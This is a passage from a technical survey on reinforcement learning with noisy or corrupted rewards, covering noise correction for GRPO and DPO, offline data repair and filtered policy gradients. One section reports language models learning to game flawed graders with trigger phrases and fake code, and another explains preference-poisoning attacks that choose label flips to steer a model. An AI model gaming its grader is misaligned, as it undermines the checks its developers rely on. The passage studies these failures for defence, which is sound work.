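| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% | 20% | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% | 50% | 65.69 | 34.98 | 38.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 52.76 | 52.56 | 53.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 52.24 | 24.87 | 31.58 |

The correction helped in every row, but the damage from noise varied widely between models. At the same error rates, Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none. At light noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat training on the true marks by more than five points. The corrected marks match the true ones only on average, so better marks can't explain this gain. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from fitting its training data too closely. The gain could also be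 due to chance.

The researchers then used real reward models as graders and estimated their error rates. They set aside 20 per cent of the GSM8K training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions, and counted the grader's mistakes on each half. With 747 examples of each kind, by their theory, the estimate of $1-e_+-e_-$ should be within about 0.11 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. However, the altered solutions may not resemble the model's own mistakes, and a grader that easily spots a changed number may still accept a plausible error in reasoning.

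One grader, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0 per cent of the altered solutions but rejected 39.2 per cent of the correct ones. Correcting for this with Dr. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K from 52.52 to 59.21 per cent, the largest gain with a real grader. The other three combinations of model and grader on GSM8K gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, with a grader that accepted 53 per cent of wrong programs, one model gained 1.5 points and the other 0.1.

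The tests with ordinary GRPO compare the surrogate reward alone with the version that also changes the divisor. All three rows are for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K:

| Source of errors | No correction | Surrogate reward only | Surrogate reward and $\sqrt Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped marks (20% false positives, 10% false negatives) | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
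| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

Because the surrogate reward cancels under GRPO, the first two columns should be the same apart from chance, yet they differ by as much as 3.65 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* treats that drop as evidence that a correction needs both parts, but by the paper's own algebra it shows how much results vary between runs. Changing the divisor improves results in every case, by 2.2 to 2.8 points, but each gain is smaller than the difference between two runs that should have been equivalent.

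### Errors that depend on the question

Each of these corrections assumes that the grader is equally likely to reject any right answer and equally likely to accept any wrong one. An incorrect answer key breaks this assumption. If the stored solution to a question is 12 and the true one is 15, the grader accepts every 12 and rejects every 15, however many answers the model writes. This is like the consistent lie about the ten actions. A correction would have to reverse the marks for that question only, which requires knowing that its key is wrong.

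In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction on such errors and gave it the true noise rates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, half of which had model-generated wrong solutions. Neither the forward correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on clean data.

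They found the same with human errors. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain English into database queries, they corrected 372 answers. Models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected sample than on the original. Models trained on the original with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on clean data.

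Random flips do much less harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without the flips. Zhu and Kang object that random flips don't resemble the fixed rules most graders follow.

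*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why a model can tolerate groups in which all the marks are reversed. The reversal turns each advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$. If this happens at random with probability $p$ each time the question comes up, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$, which has the right sign as long as $p$ is below a half. A wrong answer key reverses the marks on the same question every time, so its errors don't average out.

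Flipping the marks of single answers did more damage than reversing the marks of whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write code with a 10 per cent flip rate, its best score was 0.891 with reversed groups and 0.864 with single flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. GRPO's normalisation can explain this. If all four answers to a question are wrong, their marks are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Reversing the group changes them to 1, 1, 1 and 1, and neither set gives GRPO any training signal because the marks are all equal. But flipping one mark gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73.

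Real errors lie somewhere between these two patterns. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured them in almost 25,000 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. Eight answers averaged out errors about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. The correlation was strong for fractions, square roots and intervals, which suggests that the checker fails on particular kinds of answer. Some of the correlation may arise only because hard questions have more errors, since Xin didn't separate the two causes. Correlated errors don't bias the average surrogate reward if the error rates are right, but the formula for $Z$ assumes that errors are independent.

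Using fewer marks may work better than correcting them all. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares noise correction with a method that relies on a statistical certificate. The certificate method covered only 37 to 42 per cent of cases, against 80 to 87 per cent for noise correction, but it was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate under all five kinds of noise, including errors that depended on the grader's confidence and errors that two graders shared.

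### Errors that the model learns to exploit

Random errors reward a different wrong answer each time, so they don't reinforce any particular habit. Suppose instead that the grader accepts any answer containing a certain word. If the model writes four wrong answers and one contains the word, the marks are again 1, 0, 0 and 0, but now the answer with the word gets the advantage of 1.73 every time. The model learns to use the word more often, and the false-positive rate rises.

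This makes an error rate measured before training useless. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and the 5 per cent of wrong answers that contain the word. At first $1-e_+-e_-$ is 0.95, so a correction would barely change the marks. Once every answer contains the word, the grader accepts everything and $1-e_+-e_-$ falls to 0. Measuring the error rates again would reveal the problem, but no correction could then recover the true marks, because the observed marks no longer depend on them.

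In the "python" experiment described earlier, from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the model had to work out sums of decimal numbers. It learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect grader. When the trigger word was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept its correct working and put the word in front. Its accuracy then levelled off at 64.3 per cent. In another test, the grader accepted answers that were nearly right. By about the 50th step it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all marks were 1 and learning stalled.

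The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the loss of accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's advantage and how often the model already produced it. The frequency matters because a model can't learn to exploit a trigger it never writes. The same experiments show that false negatives are usually less dangerous because a model can learn to avoid them without getting worse at the task. For example, when the grader rejected correct answers written in English, one model switched to Chinese.

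Models also find such errors in real graders. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a language model judge tended to accept answers with a standard opening, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Retraining that judge on the known triggers prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that fooled it 9 to 31 per cent of the time. Occasional access to a trusted grader also helps, though in the arithmetic task that grader had to mark every second step to prevent collapse. Researchers haven't yet tested either of the two main noise corrections against errors of this kind.

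One response is to learn only from rejected answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach with graders whose rejections are nearly always right but whose acceptances are not. The public tests for programming problems caught 82 to 91 per cent of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones. The forward weights given earlier also reduce to learning only from rejections when $e_+ = 0$, since an accepted answer then has a weight of 0 and a rejected one a weight of −1. This stops training from directly rewarding a trigger, but the trigger can keep some of its advantage, because making rejected answers less likely makes all the others more likely, including wrong answers that the grader never rejects.

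### Flipped preference labels

Developers also train language models on human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the label records the choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these labels without first building a reward model. If each label has the same known probability $e$ of being flipped, below a half, the inversion used for rewards also corrects the training loss. Let $\ell(o)$ be the loss for the recorded label $o$ and $\ell(-o)$ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

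$$\hat\ell(o) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(o) - e\,\ell(-o)}{1-2e}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss for the true label. With a flip rate of 20 per cent, for example, the correction multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 4/3 and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite label.

An attacker can do far more with flips chosen deliberately. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simplified model in which each answer has a list of numerical features and the parameters give each feature a weight. They prove that flipping one label shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, by a fixed vector:

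$$\Delta g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the original label, 1 or −1, $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $\beta$ is a DPO setting. The shift doesn't depend on the current parameters. To make training produce a target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target. In this model, the attacker can therefore choose all the flips before training starts.

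The random-flip correction also adds a fixed vector to the gradient in this model. That vector cancels the average shift from flips spread evenly over the dataset, but the attacker picks flips whose shifts point in a different direction. If the attacker flips 50 labels out of 10,000, a defender who knows the exact flip rate of 0.5 per cent multiplies the loss for each recorded label by about 1.005 and subtracts about 0.005 times the loss for the opposite label. The correction treats honest and flipped labels alike and leaves nearly all of the attack in place.

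Yang and colleagues also show when an attack must fail. The features of any answer have length at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and reaching the target exactly takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target gradient of length 10, that is at least 50 flips. The actual number may be much higher, because the available shifts may not point in the right direction. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and they give two approximate methods for it. They also extend the analysis beyond the simplified model. In the more general setting, the shift from each flip generally depends on the current parameters, so an attacker can't treat it as fixed.

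## Repairing a stored dataset before training

Preference datasets are usually complete before training starts, and datasets of ordinary rewards can be too. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of trajectories, without acting in the environment. A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards that another agent or a person produced earlier. Offline learning suits tasks where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous.

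With a stored dataset, the defender can check a suspicious reward against what happened afterwards as well as before. They can also finish the repairs before training any policy, so a bad correction can't change which experience the agent collects, as may have happened with the reward critic in HalfCheetah. But the agent can't try an action again, so any error the repair misses stays in the data.

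*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) describes a conflict between two aims in offline learning. The new policy should improve on the behaviour in the dataset, but it should also stay close to that behaviour, because value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. Staying close to the data also limits how much harm false rewards can do.

### Finding and repairing corrupted records

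*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), short for ambient diffusion-guided dataset recovery, repairs the dataset with diffusion models. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to each example in many small steps, and the network learns to predict that noise. The trained network can then reverse these steps, turning a noisy example into one that resembles its training data.

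After $k$ steps, an example $x$ has become

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. Training normally requires clean examples, but here the defender doesn't know which records are clean. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on everything in the usual way, it spotted some corrupted records at first and then began to fit them as if they were normal.

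Their solution is to train the first model, the detector, only on heavily noised examples, from step 30 to step 100. That much noise blurs the difference between clean and corrupted records. If the corruption is Gaussian with standard deviation $\iota$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln f + \frac{1}{f} - 1\right], \qquad f = 1 + \frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}$$

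for each number in the record. With $\iota = 1$, this is about 0.097 when $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ and 0.003 when $\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$. Too much noise would also hide the corruption that the detector has to find, so it does its detecting at step 30, the lowest noise level it trained on.

The detector takes each record with the five before and five after it, and predicts the noise in the middle one. The record's score is the sum of the squared predicted noise, rescaled to between 0 and 1 across the dataset. Records that score above 0.2 are flagged as corrupted. A second diffusion model, the denoiser, trains on the unflagged records. It then processes each flagged record with its neighbours, and its output for that record replaces the original. The other records stay unchanged.

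ADG restores either the state alone or the state, action and reward together. It can't restore only the reward, so it is awkward to use against reward corruption. In the Kitchen tasks, where a simulated robot handles kitchen objects, a record contains 60 numbers for the state, 9 for the action and 1 for the reward. If only the reward is wrong, that one number in 70 has to push the score over the threshold before the denoiser changes the record. The denoiser then also rewrites the state and action, which were correct.

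*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025), the closest later work, uses a diffusion model to denoise states and rewards separately, then passes the results to an ordinary learning algorithm. It assumes that the noise in both is Gaussian, which is a mild kind of corruption for rewards.

Liu and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged records instead of repairing them, an approach whose guarantees the next section covers. Deletion did not consistently help, even when they removed every corrupted record the detector had missed. Deleting records shrinks the dataset and leaves gaps in the trajectories, which some algorithms can't handle. But their main comparison used corrupted states. A record with a false reward still has a usable state and action, so a defender could discard the reward and keep the rest.

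### Training on the data as they are

The alternative to repair is an algorithm that tolerates bad records. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method from Kostrikov and colleagues, estimates values using only actions in the dataset. The policy then learns to imitate those actions, giving each the weight

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

where $V(s)$ estimates the value of the state and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 3$, an action whose estimated advantage is 0.5 higher than another's counts about 4.5 times as much.

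Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* that IQL withstood corruption better than several other algorithms, and they traced this to its imitation step. When they kept IQL's way of learning values but trained the policy only to maximise $Q$, its score fell almost to zero.

Robust IQL makes three changes to implicit Q-learning (IQL). It puts all the numbers describing a state on a common scale. It also replaces the squared error in value learning with the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of to their squares. With the Huber threshold set to 1, an error of 1 gives a loss of 0.5 and an error of 30 gives 29.5, whereas half the squared error would be 450. Finally, it trains three or five $Q$-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. Suppose five networks estimate 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5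 and 11 for one record, and 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 for another. Both average 10, but the 25 per cent quantiles are 9.5 and 6. Corrupted records tend to cause more disagreement, so the learner gives them less weight in the imitation step, as a form of built-in reward filtering.

Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how much corruption can cost IQL, but it is too loose to explain their results. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the loss is at most

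$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $M$, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour. If only rewards are false, $\zeta$ is twice the sum of the absolute changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no two policies can differ by more than $200R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001. In their test with random rewards, $\zeta/N$ is about 9.

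Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, start from a different learner, the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action rather than estimating $Q$-values. Its inputs are the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the trajectory. One false reward therefore changes the return-to-go at its own step and at every earlier step.

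The Robust Decision Transformer also predicts rewards, and it has three defences. During training, it randomly blanks out parts of its internal representation so it doesn't rely too heavily on any one input. It weights each recorded action or reward by $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the prediction error. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99, and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02. Halfway through training, it starts replacing recorded values that are unusually far from its predictions, and recalculates the return-to-go from the new rewards.

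The Robust Decision Transformer recovers rewards without a separate model. However, Xu and colleagues switched on reward correction only when the rewards were corrupted and action correction only when the actions were, and a real defender might not know which were corrupted. By the time corrections began in a test with corrupted actions, 80 to 90 per cent of the values it flagged were corrupted.

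Other work extends robust training without repairing the data first. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) uses Bayesian estimates of uncertainty. It reports an average gain of 22.4 per cent when random errors affect several parts of the data at once, but its method beat earlier ones in only 7 of 12 settings where random errors affected one part. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) improves IQL and robust IQL by looking for solutions where small changes to the network barely raise the loss. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) covers agents that learn first from stored data and then by acting, with corruption in both phases.

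### What the attacker knew

The experiments by Yang, Xu and Liu and their colleagues share a set of simulated tasks and nearly the same attacks. In the main tests, the researchers corrupted a randomly chosen 30 per cent of the records. For random reward corruption, they replaced each chosen reward with a number drawn uniformly from −30 to 30. They used this wide range because offline algorithms tolerated smaller random errors. For adversarial reward corruption, they multiplied each chosen reward by −1.

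To make adversarial changes to states and actions, the attacker first trained an agent on the clean data. It then searched in 100 small steps for the change that most lowered that agent's estimate of the record's value, moving each number by at most one standard deviation.

None of these attacks is adaptive in either sense used earlier. The attacker has the clean data but doesn't follow the victim's learning or take the repair step into account. It also doesn't choose which records to corrupt. The reward attack is weaker still, because the attacker reverses rewards without working out which reversals would do the most damage.

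Neither reward attack should change which policy is best. If random numbers that average to zero replace 30 per cent of the rewards for an action, the average observed reward is $0.7r$, where $r$ is the true reward. If 30 per cent change sign, the average is $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$. Both averages are positive multiples of the true reward, so the attacks mainly add variance.

Tests with corruption twice as large support this explanation. Random rewards between −60 and 60 still leave an average of $0.7r$, and robust IQL's scores hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 81.5 on Walker2d and from 84.8 to 85.0 on Hopper. Multiplying the chosen rewards by −2 leaves an average of only $0.7r - 0.6r = 0.1r$, and robust IQL's score on Hopper fell from 65.8 to 35.5. On Walker2d it fell only from 85.0 to 81.1, while ordinary IQL's score fell from 73.5 to 22.9. A factor beyond about −2.3 would turn the average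 negative and make the worst behaviour look best, but these experiments went no further than −2.

### Results on the shared tasks

Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Each score in the table is an average over nine tasks with little data: three tasks for walking or hopping robots with a tenth of the usual dataset, three Kitchen tasks, and three tasks for a robot hand with a hundredth of the usual dataset. The scores for reward corruption come from Xu and colleagues. The other rows are averages of the task scores that Liu and colleagues report.

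| Corrupted part | Kind of corruption | Robust IQL | With ADG | Decision Transformer | With ADG | Robust Decision Transformer | With ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Random | 34.7 | not tested | 50.9 | not tested | 63.5 | not tested |
| Reward only | Adversarial | 39.2 | not tested | 54.7 | not tested | 61.5 | not tested |
| State only | Random | 25.4 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
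| State only | Adversarial | 32.0 | 39.1 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 53.7 | 58.2 |
| State, action and reward | Random | 24.3 | 38.0 | 29.0 | 38.1 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| State, action and reward | Adversarial | 26.3 | 37.8 | 47.5 | 53.8 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

ADG raised the average score by 4 to 14 points in every available comparison. In three of the four rows with ADG scores, repairing the data for an ordinary Decision Transformer worked better than training the robust version on unrepaired data. The exception was random corruption of all three parts, where the robust version scored 53.9 against 38.1. Liu and colleagues used only four random starts per task, and some individual scores varied by more than 20 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

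Liu and colleagues never corrupted rewards alone, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. When they corrupted states, actions and rewards together, they did so in the same records, so a damaged state or action could indicate that the reward was false. They also ran no test that repaired the rewards but left the damaged states and actions in place, so the gains can't be credited to better rewards.

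In the Kitchen tasks, where rewards are rare, ADG slightly lowered the Robust Decision Transformer's scores under random corruption of all three parts, from 60.6 to 60.0, 45.6 to 43.8 and 39.4 to 35.6. These drops are well within the variation between runs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rare rewards may be a problem for the method. A window of 11 steps may not include the actions that earned a reward, so a genuine reward can look like an error.

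With larger datasets, robust IQL does much better. These are its scores from Yang and colleagues when only the rewards were corrupted:

| Task | Imitation without rewards | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 42.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Walker2d | 16.0 | 65.3 | 83.2 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Hopper | 19.5 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
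| Average | 23.8 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |

Plain imitation ignores rewards, so false ones can't affect it. It does far worse than robust IQL on the full datasets. On the nine smaller tasks, it averages 38.9, while robust IQL averages 34.7 under random reward corruption and 39.2 under adversarial corruption. With so little data, robust IQL got no clear benefit from the rewards.

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on the full datasets with random reward corruption. Robust IQL averaged 60.4 and the Robust Decision Transformer 59.0, even though the team trained robust IQL for only a third as long as its inventors did. The Robust Decision Transformer's large lead under reward corruption was therefore limited to small datasets.

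### When the false rewards agree

ADG learns what is normal from the corrupted dataset itself, so it can't correct the consistently false rewards for the ten actions. It treats records that all show the same false reward as clean.

A few correct records would make things worse. Suppose 90 per cent of the cleaning robot's records of sweeping the hall show a reward of 3, the other 10 per cent show the true reward of 1, and nothing else distinguishes them. At a noise level of $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$, an ideal detector that receives a 3 estimates the clean value as 2.97 and the squared noise as about 0.001. When it receives a 1, it estimates the clean value as 2.10 and the squared noise as about 1.2. It therefore flags the correct records, and the denoiser, which was trained on the incorrect ones, changes their rewards to 3.

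The repair can still work when the false values all agree. Liu and colleagues also tested missing data by setting 30 per cent of the actions to zero, and ADG raised the score from 3.8 to 31.3 on HalfCheetah, from 14.0 to 45.5 on Hopper and from 7.2 to 32.7 on Walker2d. Clean data gave 38.9, 81.8 and 59.9. The repair worked because the missing actions were scattered at random, so correct actions outnumbered zeros in similar situations. An attacker who corrupted the same share of the dataset but concentrated on one room or one action would remove that majority. None of these experiments tested such an attack.

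### Whether rewards justify the extra model

On the full datasets, repairing the rewards could add little to robust IQL's score. Yang and colleagues report that corruption of all kinds lowered its average score by 17 per cent to 60.0 in the random tests and by 22 per cent to 56.2 in the adversarial tests, which implies a score of about 72 on clean data. With only the rewards corrupted, it scored 70.5 in the random tests and 65.0 in the adversarial tests, so even a perfect repair would gain only about 2 and 7 points respectively.

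Small datasets may leave more room for improvement, but methods that need less computation have already produced gains on them. The Robust Decision Transformer beat the standard Decision Transformer by 12.6 points under random reward corruption and 6.8 under adversarial corruption, while adding about 5 per cent to the training time on Walker2d. Most of the benefit under reward corruption seems to come from giving less weight to badly predicted values rather than from replacing them.

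ADG took 0.78 hours on the same task, including both models and the repair. Liu and colleagues point out that this is less than any of the learning algorithms needs, but the defender has to run ADG as well as a learning algorithm, which adds 20 per cent to IQL's 3.9 hours and 64 per cent to the Decision Transformer's 1.22. The extra time may be worthwhile for repairing corrupted states, where the measured gains are substantial and simpler corrections have failed. Xu and colleagues found that correcting states with their own model's predictions lowered its scores.

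When only the rewards need repair, a simpler method than ADG should be tested first. A small network that predicts the average observed reward, like the estimator from Romoff and colleagues, should remove most of the variance that both reward attacks add. Liu and colleagues did not compare ADG with such a network.

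## Discarding suspect rewards instead of repairing them

Liu and colleagues tried deleting flagged records from stored datasets instead of repairing them, but this did not consistently improve results. Deletion still has an advantage over generative repair, because researchers have proved limits on the damage an attacker can still do, even one who sees everything the learner does. The main result, from Zhang and colleagues (2021), covers an attacker who can rewrite any reward or next state in a share $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes.

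This attacker is stronger than those in most earlier proofs because it sees the action and the honest reward before choosing a false one. The earlier attackers had to choose before an episode began, so a learner could protect itself by acting partly at random. The number of corrupt episodes here also grows with the length of training. Zhang and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for handling false rewards and false transitions together. Its regret bound for $C$ corrupt episodes out of $T$ is of order $C\sqrt{T}$, which is useless once $C$ reaches $\sqrt{T}$. For a million episodes, that is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

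### A filter inside the policy gradient

Zhang and colleagues start from the natural policy gradient, a method that improves a policy in rounds. In each round the agent runs a batch of episodes, and each episode supplies one data point: a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$ that describes a state and an action, and an estimate of the return that followed. Linear regression finds the weights $w$ for which $w^\top\phi(s,a)$ best predicts these returns. The policy then shifts towards actions with high predictions:

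$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\, e^{\eta\, w^\top\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An attacker can influence the policy only by changing $w$, so the regression is the natural place for a filter.

Filtered policy gradient replaces ordinary regression with SEVER, a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues. SEVER first fits the weights $w$ to all the data. For each data point, it computes the gradient of the squared error, which measures how strongly the point pulls on the weights and in which direction. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each point by the squared distance of its gradient from the average along that direction. If the average score is below a limit, SEVER accepts the fit. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, drops every point at or above the cutoff, and fits the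 weights again. This removes some clean points too, but on average each pass removes at least as many corrupted points as clean ones.

### One large lie and ten small ones

Suppose an agent has tried action A 100 times. A's clean rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, equally often, so they average 1 and have a variance of 0.25. Action B's rewards average 1.05 and nobody tampers with them, so the agent should choose B. For a single action, SEVER's test only checks whether the variance of the rewards is too high. Let the limit be 0.5, twice the variance of A's clean rewards.

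An attacker who changes one reward from 1.5 to 1,000 raises A's average to about 11 and the variance to almost 10,000. The false reward's score is about 8,900 times the highest score of any uncorrupted reward, so the random cutoff removes only the false reward in all but about one in 8,900 draws. A's average then returns to about 1, and the agent chooses B.

Suppose the attacker instead changes ten of the 0.5s to 1.5. A's average rises to 1.1, so the agent chooses A and loses 0.05 each time. The variance falls slightly, to 0.24, and the filter accepts every reward. A stricter limit would not help, because honest rewards are also 1.5 half the time. The ten changes total 10, compared with 998.5 for the single large change.

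The attacker can do more damage by pushing the variance closer to the limit. Ten false rewards of 2.7 raise the average to 1.17 and the variance to about 0.49, which is still within the limit. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the rewards is false and honest rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, a variance limit lets the attacker place the false rewards at a distance of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the honest average. This shifts the overall average by about $\varepsilon \times \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon} = \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

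### Why some error must remain

A better filter could reduce this error but not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is an environment where, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policy's return is at least $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ below the best possible return. Their proof uses false transitions, but the argument also works with false rewards alone.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A second action gives 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in one world and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in another, and 0 otherwise. The safe action is better in the first world and worse in the second, by $\varepsilon/2$ each time. In the first world, an attacker changes 0s to 1s in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the second action's trials, which raises its apparent success rate to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The observed rewards now follow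 exactly the same distribution as in the second world without an attacker, so the learner behaves the same way in both. In at least one of them, it picks the wrong action at least half the time.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, an action that succeeds 45 per cent of the time can appear to succeed 55 per cent of the time. More data can't reveal the corruption, because the number of rewards the attacker may change grows with the data. By chance the attacker may need slightly more changes than this limit allows, but the limit is enough at least half the time, and half of a half gives the theorem's 1/4. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears when one outcome fixes the reward on every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the unavoidable loss is then 0.5 out of a possible 10.

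Neither method in the paper is guaranteed to get this close. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the unfiltered natural policy gradient loses at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The filtered version can handle false rewards of any size, but its bound is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants left out, the lower limit is 0.01, the unfiltered bound is 0.1 and the filtered bound is 0.32.

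These exponents come from the regression. Bounded false rewards shift the average gradient by order $\varepsilon$, which adds order $\varepsilon$ to the squared prediction error. The policy's loss grows with the square root of that error, so it is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. SEVER's variance test allows a larger gradient shift, of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as in the example with ten small lies, so the policy's loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

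The constants matter too. For a task with a finite table of states, the unfiltered bound is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training episodes' starting points cover the situations that the best policy meets. With two actions, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound exceeds 10, the highest possible return, unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. Both guarantees also need good starting points. For a version that explores by itself, the bound grows to order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and that version covers only bounded false rewards.

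### Tests on simulated robots, and later bounds

Zhang and colleagues added a filter to TRPO, then a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained it on six MuJoCo tasks with three random starts each. The attacker corrupted 1 per cent of episodes, reversing the sign of their rewards and multiplying them by a factor $\delta$. For each learner, the researchers tried factors from 1 to 64 and kept the most harmful. For ordinary TRPO this was always 64, and it failed completely on every task. The filtered version did about as well under attack as ordinary TRPO did on clean rewards. On Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO withstood factors of up to 4, while the filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew.

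If the attacker picks episodes at random, the average observed reward is $(0.99 - 0.01\delta)$ times the true one. At $\delta = 64$ it is still 0.35 times the true reward, so ordinary TRPO probably failed because of extreme values, not because the average had the wrong sign. At $\delta = 100$ the average is slightly negative. In a separate test at that setting, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards with ordinary TRPO but still ran forwards with the filtered version.

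These results show that the filter works well against large corruptions, which are the easiest to catch. The attacker adjusted the size of the corruption to the learner but never changed its form, and the researchers did not test small coordinated changes. The tested filter also differed from the one in the proof. The theory doesn't require the defender to know $\varepsilon$, but the tested filter always dropped a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the time steps, even when there was no attack, so the defender had to supply an upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

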